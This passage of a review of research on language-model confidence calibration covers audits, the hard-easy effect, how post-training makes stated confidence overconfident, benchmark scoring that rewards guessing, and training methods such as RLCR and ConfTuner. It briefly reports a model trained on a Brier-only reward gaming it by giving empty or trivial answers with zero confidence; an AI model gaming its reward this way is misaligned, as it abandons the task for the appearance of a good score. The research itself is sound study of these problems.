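The exact numbers call for caution because the grader searched each answer for the expected text, so it sometimes marked a right answer wrong for writing "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez tried a matcher that accepts such variants, 46 verdicts across the six models changed from wrong to right, about one in six of all the wrong verdicts. He also found two defective questions. These problems make the models look more overconfident than they were, but they can't explain the whole gap between confidence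 and accuracy. With the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was 98.5%, which would be calibrated if it had about two wrong answers out of 123. The grader counted 21, and the two defective questions can explain at most six of them.

Across all six models in the whole-folder condition, 72% of the wrong answers carried a confidence of 80 or more, though that share fell to about half under a provisional regrading. The test had only 41 questions, and three attempts at the same question aren't independent. Sánchez works for the company Toryx and argues that buyers should demand a checkable trail of evidence instead of relying on a model's confidence. He used Claude models, including Fable 5, to help with the analysis and drafting.

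### Hard questions and easy questions

Sánchez's table shows what psychologists call the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence varies less than their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, and its main analyses were registered in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from law school admission tests, where they scored 59% on average. On the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

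Tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. LifeEval avoids the two main problems with Humanity's Last Exam, since it has no answer key that could contain errors and its questions weren't selected for being hard for models.

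The models still showed the hard-easy effect, meaning they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. With a one-year margin, they stated 34.2% confidence on average but were correct 9.6% of the time, making them about 25 points overconfident. With a 20-year margin on the same questions, they stated 80.5% and were correct 92.0% of the time, making them about 12 points underconfident.

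The strength of the effect varied by model. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, while six ordinary chat models averaged 0.150. Accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, so the reasoning models were better at judging their chances. But difficulty is unusually easy to see on LifeEval, because a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. The life tables may also have been in the training data. An obscure trap in an exam question hides the question's difficulty, which may be why reasoning models that do well on LifeEval can still be miscalibrated by 40 or 50 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

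Newer models' stated confidence can look very accurate on easy questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions. After the researchers removed one disputed question, the models answered 92% and 91% of the rest correctly, with ECEs of 0.048 and 0.029 and AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. These figures are among the best reported for elicited confidence, but they rest on only eight errors by Claude and nine by DeepSeek. The researchers checked by hand only the answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and reversed seven verdicts. This check could not catch wrong answers that the grader had marked right, so any remaining grading mistakes make the models look better than they are.

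### How the request changes the number

Meyer and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on how a researcher asks for confidence. They first compared having the model state its confidence together with its answer and having it judge the fixed answer in a second call. For DeepSeek Flash, asking afterwards raised the ECE from 0.029 to 0.133 because its stated confidence became too low, averaging 78% for answers that were right 91% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the ECE rose only from 0.048 to 0.075, and the AUROC improved slightly. A researcher who used only the second method would have called DeepSeek Flash underconfident rather than well calibrated.

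They then changed the wording and scale of the second request. One version paraphrased the question and asked for a number from 0 to 100. Another asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from one. Confidence in an individual answer moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% cutoff solely because the wording changed. An assistant that hedged every answer below 80% would therefore hedge different answers depending on how its developer phrased an internal instruction.

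*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed fairly stable when the scale or individual words in the prompt changed. It was less stable when the prompt offered verbal phrases to choose from, especially in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. This fits with the results of Meyer and colleagues. A new prompt can shift most scores by a few points and leave their order largely intact, which has little effect on ranking answers but can substantially change which ones pass a fixed cutoff.

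Kim and Kang also tested whether token scores or stated confidence better separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token scores had 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. This change in the preceding text switched which signal had the higher AUROC in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and statistical uncertainty was too small to explain the switch. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and very little from where the answer began. So when a paper finds stated confidence better or worse than token probabilities, the result may depend on its particular setup.

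How overconfident models appear also depends on the grading rule. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, measured accuracy fell by about 11 points, so the models looked more overconfident even though their outputs were the same.

Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, and the results cast more doubt on stated confidence than the prompt effects do. On average, a right answer got only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The right answer got less confidence in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%. Rewriting a right answer in its more usual form raised confidence by 11 points on a trivia set. The models' stated confidence seems to partly reflect how familiar an answer looks. These were open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

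### Model, difficulty or prompt

In every study that varied question difficulty, models were overconfident on hard questions and calibrated or slightly underconfident on easy ones. Difficulty can change the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 30 points or more for the same models. The prompt matters less for recent large models, usually changing the gap by less than 10 points, although changing only the timing of the request turned DeepSeek Flash's result from good to mediocre.

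Models differ in how accurate their stated confidence is, most of all on hard questions. Two entries on Humanity's Last Exam had nearly identical accuracy but calibration errors of 20 and 51. On easy questions such differences almost vanish, because a model that always states 95% appears well calibrated when it is right 95% of the time. A single test can therefore rank models by how well their usual confidence happens to match the test's difficulty. This happened in the chart and document tests, which ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in opposite orders.

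This limits what a developer can fix with a simple correction. Subtracting 16 points from every confidence level GPT-5.6 Sol states would roughly calibrate it on Sánchez's document questions but make it 15 points underconfident on his charts. A correction can work for all users only if the model's stated confidence falls when a question is hard for it. The reasoning models' confidence fell this way on LifeEval when the difficulty was obvious, but the results on open conjectures suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence falls only weakly when the difficulty is hidden.

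From 2025 to 2026, stated confidence came much closer to accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, mainly because accuracy rose. Evidence that models also got better at judging their own answers is more mixed. The second entry on the November leaderboard and the advantage of reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' tests suggest that they did. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on Confidence Bench than Google's older 2.5 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, gave almost every document answer a confidence above 90%. Of the tests described here, only Humanity's Last Exam has comparable results from both years, and rising accuracy alone would have improved its calibration figures.

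## What fine-tuning does to calibration

Many of the models in the previous section stated nearly the same high confidence whether a question was easy or hard. All of them had gone through post-training. Base models, which have not, often do much better on one test of calibration.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Developers train a base model to predict the next token and score each prediction with the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01.

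Suppose the training text contains many sentences that give the day of the week when a small museum is closed. The day is Monday in 60% of them and Tuesday in 40%, and nothing else in the sentence indicates which. If the model gives Monday probability q and Tuesday 1 − q, its average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is 0.98 at q = 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.67, at q = 0.6. Log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving Monday a probability equal to its actual frequency, 60%.

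*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to whole responses. Suppose a model gives the group of responses above some probability threshold more total probability than the group's share of real text. Scaling those probabilities down a little would lower the loss, and ordinary training should already have made such a simple improvement. The argument covers only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

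A base model's calibration measures how well its probabilities match the text it predicts, whether or not that text is true. If most websites give the wrong closing day for a museum, a well-trained base model will give the wrong day a high probability. On exam questions, the most likely answer is usually also the correct one, because most published exams come with the right answers.

The measurements on exam questions fit the theory. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on a large collection of multiple-choice questions. The probability that the largest models gave to each lettered option closely matched how often that option was right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But the models were well calibrated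 only if they saw the options before choosing, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

### The GPT-4 result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For each question it recorded the token probabilities of A, B, C and D, then checked how often the options in each probability band were right. Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.007 to about 0.074. It did not change GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice questions in the professional and academic exams that OpenAI tried.

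This result is for token probabilities on questions with four fixed options, and chat users see neither. The ECE also counts all four options, and a model gives most wrong options a probability near zero, which keeps the average gap between probability and accuracy small. So 0.074 is not comparable with the errors of 0.4 or 0.5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Nobody outside OpenAI can easily repeat the comparison on a current assistant, because leading developers generally don't release their base models. They don't publish the comparison either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

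Kadavath and colleagues had already seen a similar loss in 2022, when their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated. They then raised the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. A temperature of 2.5 turns a 95% probability on one of two options into about 76%. That single setting largely fixed calibration on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the probabilities but left most of the information in them. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

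In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, it improved calibration after RLHF by 10% to 50% compared with earlier corrections.

Adjusting the temperature doesn't fix the wording, though. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models still produced more phrases of certainty than of doubt at the maximum temperature.

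### Stated confidence after fine-tuning

If post-training distorts token probabilities, a developer can ask the model for its confidence instead. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions covering trivia, science and common misconceptions. The stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the same model's token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. So the GPT-4 result on token probabilities doesn't settle how well an assistant can state its confidence.

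Tian and colleagues' result doesn't settle the question either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and fine-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The table averages its ECE figures over the six models. The middle column shows the fine-tuned models with the plain prompt that suits a base model, and the last column shows them with the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

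| Confidence signal | Base model | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about an option | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning made all four signals less well calibrated, even though accuracy rose by about five points over the same steps. Most of the decline in calibration came before the chat format was introduced. The fine-tuned models' stated confidence was much less well calibrated than their token probabilities, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found.

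Part of the disagreement comes from the design. The researchers made each model rate all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that stated 86% for every option would get an ECE of 0.61. An assistant in ordinary use states confidence only in the answer it chose, which is right far more often than one time in four. The table is better evidence that fine-tuning raises confidence than of how wrong an assistant's stated confidence usually is.

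The base models also did badly when asked for a percentage. This makes sense because the log loss argument doesn't apply to stated confidence. A base model learns to predict which number a writer would put after "how confident are you?", and the writers of its training text were not reporting the model's own chance of being right. Post-training could have taught the models this missing skill, but in these six models it made stated confidence worse.

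### What raters reward

When raters can't check which of two replies is right, they tend to prefer the one that sounds surer, as users generally do. RLHF trains the assistant to score well with a reward model, which predicts raters' preferences, so training pushes the assistant toward sounding sure.

*Relying on the Unreliable* examines one such reward model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The model scored plain statements at 4.03, statements with a marker of certainty at 0.82 and hedged statements at −1.86. At least this reward model, then, gave its highest scores to statements that left confidence out, which readers tend to take as nearly certain.

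*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often favored highly confident responses whether or not they were correct, according to the summary in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration after alignment to a related effect called preference collapse, in which a model trained on preferences gives almost no probability to alternative answers that might be correct. Of the methods it compares on one open model, Olmo2-7B, direct preference optimization (DPO) produced the worst calibration. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

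Other evidence suggests that the damage happens earlier in post-training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured ECE after each stage. Instruction tuning, the supervised stage in which a model imitates sample replies, significantly worsened calibration. Three subsequent rounds of RLHF caused no significant further harm.

Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration even though it uses the same log loss as pretraining, because log loss calibrates a model to whatever text it trains on. If the sample replies all give one flat answer, with no hedges and no errors left in, the model learns to reply that way. In the same experiments, synthetic training data with an unrepresentative distribution did more damage. The study is from 2023 and RLHF methods have changed since, so it doesn't show that RLHF is harmless to calibration in general. It does show that people's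 preference for confident answers can't fully explain the damage.

### Rewarding only right answers

In RLVR, a program rather than a rater gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The museum example shows how this damages calibration even when the program never makes a mistake. If the model answers "Monday" with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. Answering Monday 60% of the time, as it learned to do under log loss, earns 0.52. Answering Monday every time earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes q toward 1, and the model eventually gives 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

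Token probabilities can't fully satisfy both log loss, which rewards a model for giving each possible answer its true probability, and a checker, which rewards it for always choosing the most likely answer.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked calibration while training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on math problems. It tested the model on problems from a 2024 competition, with eight attempts at each. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and individual scores varied less from answer to answer. The paper measured overconfidence with a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, because rising accuracy can lower ordinary ECE by itself. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, which raised that error by only about a sixth, from 0.312 to 0.362.

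Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that this kind of reward inherently produces overconfidence. They conclude that any model with the highest possible reward puts all its probability on a single correct response. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that spread its probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward. Certainty about a correct response also isn't overconfidence. The problem arises on questions like the one about museums, where the model can't tell which answer is right but still gains by committing to one.

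The second proof is more useful. It shows that if a model is overconfident, its confidence depends on which responses it is likely to give, and its more confident responses are more often right, then the changes that raise its accuracy also work against calibration. Two earlier methods that added a calibration term to the reward had this conflict on the same competition problems. Both lowered the calibration error but were less accurate than plain RLVR.

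The proof assumes that the same probabilities must provide both the answer and the confidence. Ma and colleagues avoided the conflict by having the model write its confidence after its answer and rewarding each separately, which preserved the accuracy gains.

### Models trust their own answers more

An assistant also treats an answer differently when the conversation shows that the assistant gave it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this by asking how likely an answer is to be correct in two versions of a conversation with the same question and answer. In one version the assistant has answered "B", and in the other the user's question includes the answer "B".

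On MMLU, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. When models chose from a scale of phrases, the difference was 27 points. Across models, the difference in percentages ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

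The researchers explain this as a kind of self-consistency. If the model gave an answer, it must have had good reason to, or it would have given another. That inference is reasonable in normal use, since a model usually gives the answer it rates highest. It fails in the MMLU test because the researchers put every option into the assistant's turn, including the three wrong ones. But the effect doesn't depend on that setup. On math word problems and on MMLU questions without listed options, stated percentages were 10 and 17 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, and calibration was worse for those answers too.

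The model trusted its own answer more than the user's, which is the opposite of what sycophancy would predict. It is less clear whether post-training created this effect, because the experiment needs a chat format, which base models don't normally use. Kadavath and colleagues noticed in 2022 that base models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people. They suggested that a model's own errors are by nature the ones it finds plausible, or that the model is overconfident about its own answers.

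Moving the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence reduced overconfidence considerably, and developers can do this without retraining the model. But it only helps when the confidence is asked for separately. When an assistant tells the visitor to Paris that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays, it writes any "I think" in its own turn, as part of the answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

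Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models keep the problem going. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank "I don't know" below a passable reply that contains invented facts.

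A developer who tunes a model to score well on tests that penalize expressing uncertainty will end up with a model that guesses. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few hallucination tests doesn't help much as long as the main leaderboards keep penalizing models for expressing uncertainty.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to set the penalties to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

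p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t, so a model gains on average by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2, and at 75% it makes no difference. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, which is the rule on AA-Omniscience, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At t = 0 the penalty is zero, as in ordinary grading.

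Kalai and colleagues say each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, which AA-Omniscience doesn't do. If the penalty isn't stated, cautious models do better on tests with high penalties and bold ones on tests with low penalties, so developers would argue over which penalty is fair. If the question states the threshold, a model that can estimate its own chance of being right does best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues also want established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes, to adopt the scheme so that no developer can ignore it.

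The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim that test scores explain how assistants behave is an inference. The paper doesn't train models under the two kinds of grading and compare them. The inference is plausible because RLVR often trains models on this kind of right-or-wrong score. The scheme also rewards only the decision about whether to answer, so an assistant could follow it perfectly and still express the same confidence in every answer above the threshold.

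### Restoring calibration after reinforcement learning

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that post-training can also improve calibration. It compares further supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B with further reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data. Qwen3-4B is an open 4-billion-parameter model whose original training ended with reinforcement learning. The confidence scores were token probabilities. For tasks with fixed labels, the score was the probability of the chosen label, and for open questions it was the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct.

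| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After more reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the ECE by almost 80%. It also improved discrimination, which applying the same temperature to every answer could not have done. Accuracy rose as well, but only because the researchers chose the training examples carefully. Fine-tuning on the original solutions to a set of math word problems lowered accuracy on that set from 92.5% to 83.1%. Using the model's own correct solutions instead raised it to 94.6%.

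The improvement was useful in a system Xie, Liu and Yao built, which looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a cutoff. With the released model, moving the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed how often the system looked something up, because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the lookup rate rose from 2% to 84% over the same range. A cutoff of 0.7 gave 95% of the accuracy gain of always looking up documents, with 58% of the lookups.

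This experiment doesn't show that calibration would carry over to new kinds of questions, because the fine-tuning covered the same seven tasks as the tests. The training data also included examples of the yes-or-no question about the model's own answers. Log loss on that question rewards the model for giving "Yes" the right probability, so the fine-tuning in effect trained calibration directly. That also explains how supervised fine-tuning could repair calibration here and damage it in the 2023 experiments, where the examples taught something different.

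The other two rows don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that reinforcement learning and DPO degraded confidence. Both methods lowered the ECE. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute this to higher accuracy, which accounts for most of the change after reinforcement learning and about two thirds of it after DPO. DPO did worsen the AUROC. The table shows that more training of these kinds failed to fix the problem, but it doesn't show that the training made the problem much worse.

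Results from models that also take images are just as mixed. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration error after fine-tuning. For example, LLaVA-13B's error rose from 0.101 to 0.139 on one test and fell from 0.207 to 0.096 on another. But for three models on two tests, average confidence rose in all six cases, and in five of them it rose by more than accuracy did. LLaVA-13B's error fell on the second test because the model had been about 21 points underconfident before fine-tuning and was about 9 points overconfident afterward.

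Reasoning models also complicate the view that reinforcement learning ruins calibration, since developers rely heavily on RLVR to make them. In the life expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, the reasoning models were much better calibrated than the ordinary chat models, possibly because a model that works through a problem at length can review its dead ends before it states a number. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasons, stated about 98% on every task in Sánchez's audit. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Yoon and colleagues (2025), want researchers to test calibration along the whole chain of reasoning, because an overconfident early step can undermine every later step.

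### Inherent damage or a choice of reward

The argument that fine-tuning inherently damages calibration rests on the conflict between accuracy and calibration in Ma and colleagues' second proof. That conflict is real for token probabilities. A developer who wants the best possible answers will want the model to give the most likely answer every time, and its token probabilities will then overstate the chance that this answer is correct. Rewarding accuracy alone will keep causing this, however well the answers are checked.

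But that argument doesn't apply to confidence that the model states separately. An assistant would serve the visitor to Paris best by always giving the most likely closing day and saying that it is 60% sure. Plain RLVR doesn't reward stating that confidence, and raters may mark it down. Results have improved where researchers have changed the reward. For instance, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the model's own token-level confidence, and improved calibration on math and multiple-choice questions without harming accuracy. So most of the damage seems to come from what developers reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

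The fixes described here are less impressive than the work that identified the problem. Most of them adjust token probabilities. Ma and colleagues' method and moving the answer into a user message do improve stated confidence, but only when the model gives it separately from the answer, and the tests used questions with checkable answers. An assistant with well-calibrated token probabilities still has to learn when to say "I think", and rewarding correct answers doesn't teach it that.

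## Training a model to state its confidence accurately

Since 2025, several research groups have tried training models with a reward that depends on the confidence they state. Most of them base the reward on the squared error in the Brier score, a measure used to grade forecasts.

### Why a squared penalty favors the true chance

Suppose a model has a chance p of being right and states a confidence c. If the answer is right, the penalty is (1 − c)². If it is wrong, the penalty is c². The expected penalty is therefore

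p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when c = p and positive otherwise. In the earlier example, six answers in ten were right, so p = 0.6 and the best confidence to state was 60%.

Training a model this way doesn't require knowing p, the probability that an answer is right. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, and over many similar questions the penalties favor a stated confidence that matches the success rate. But p depends on what the model can tell apart, so the reward can't make up for a model's inability to distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't.

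Training on this penalty alone is risky, because its second term, p(1 − p), is also zero at p = 0. A model can avoid any penalty by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Brier penalty alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

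They fixed this by adding one point for a right answer. If the model states its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely it is. In the museum example, "Monday, 60%" earns 0.36 on average, "Monday, 100%" earns 0.20 and "Tuesday, 40%" earns 0.16.

Other proper scoring rules don't always combine with accuracy this well. If log loss replaces the squared penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw at most five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The Brier version predicted 34% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02, while the version trained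 with log loss gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On real questions the log loss version did not do this, and it was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

As a side effect, the Brier-type p² reward gives a model less incentive than plain RLVR to improve on the questions it usually gets wrong. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under plain RLVR, which rewards only right answers, both improvements add 0.10.

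### A Brier penalty inside reinforcement learning

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For each question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program grades the answer and computes the reward.

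Their main training set was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers deleted one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs included, and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

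| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a second model that rates answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

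On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the expected calibration error (ECE) to less than a tenth of RLVR's and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tests it halved the error to 0.21, which means that stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 points on average. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this is high, and that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Results were similar when the models were trained on math problems instead. RLCR's ECE was 0.10 on math, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.49.

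The RLVR row is a weak baseline because nobody had trained that model to state confidence. The researchers got its confidence number by adding a request for one to the end of its reply. The second model is a fairer comparison because it is as large as the first and only predicts whether an answer is right. It came close to RLCR on calibration but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar tests.

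The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of doubts did. Prompting the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09.

The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which encourages the model to answer only when it is at least 50% sure. This resembles the grading scheme that Kalai and colleagues want for benchmarks. When the researchers then asked the model for a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, barely better than RLVR's. The model had learned little more than whether each answer's chance of being right was above or below 50%.

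RLCR's gains depended on the starting model. When training started from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, RLCR's error on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. When it started from Qwen3-8B, RLCR's error was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for RLVR.

### Fine-tuning the confidence alone

RLCR trains the answers and the confidence together, while *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains only the confidence. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:". The researchers record the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 as the next piece of text, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. Each of the 101 numbers has a squared penalty, and the training loss is the average of those penalties, weighted by the model's probabilities.

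If the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "40", the loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.4², or about 0.62. Training lowers this loss by moving probability from "90" to "40" and below. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

The method takes little compute because it needs only one graded answer per question. Earlier methods needed a target confidence for every training example, estimated by sampling many answers or querying another model. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions for about four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows their average results over the four other tests, which cover math, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

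| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before | HotpotQA ECE, after | Other tests ECE, before | Other tests ECE, after | Accuracy on all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

Some losses of accuracy were larger than the averages suggest. Ministral lost almost six points on the multi-step reasoning test. Qwen remained badly miscalibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on, although its loss function was the same in theory. Li and colleagues say that data quality, model architecture and the course of optimization also affect the result.

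The choice of training questions also affected calibration. When the researchers trained Llama on grade school math instead of HotpotQA, its ECE fell to 0.08 on math but was 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.04 when they trained it on HotpotQA.

Two of their side experiments are more relevant to a chat assistant than the main results. In the first, they asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in its answer, without asking for a number. It produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", which GPT-4o converted to percentages. The average ECE was 0.15, against 0.19 for the untrained model, and the AUROC was 0.68 against 0.62. Some of what the model learned from numbers therefore carried over to words, but the improvement was modest, and the model hedged because a prompt told it to.

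In the second experiment, the model stated its confidence before its answer, and the average ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18. An assistant that writes "I think the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays" also states its confidence before its answer, when it has the least information to base it on. A reasoning model may avoid this problem by choosing an answer before it starts the visible reply.

Li and colleagues also used the trained Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Developers could in principle attach a small rater to a large assistant, but the Llama model's AUROC was only 0.63, so it was poor at identifying wrong answers.

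### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, MIT EECS's public account of RLCR, describes the method as fixing overconfidence without giving up any accuracy. But RLCR was one of the two methods that lost accuracy when Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B. On problems from a 2024 math competition, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with plain RLVR.

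Their other results suggest where the loss comes from. On the three easier math tests, RLCR was about two to three points more accurate than an RLVR model that also had to state its confidence. On the two hardest tests, it was seven and four points less accurate. We would expect this pattern from a reward that rises with p², because the same gain in accuracy adds less reward on problems the model usually fails. Other differences between the tests could also explain it.

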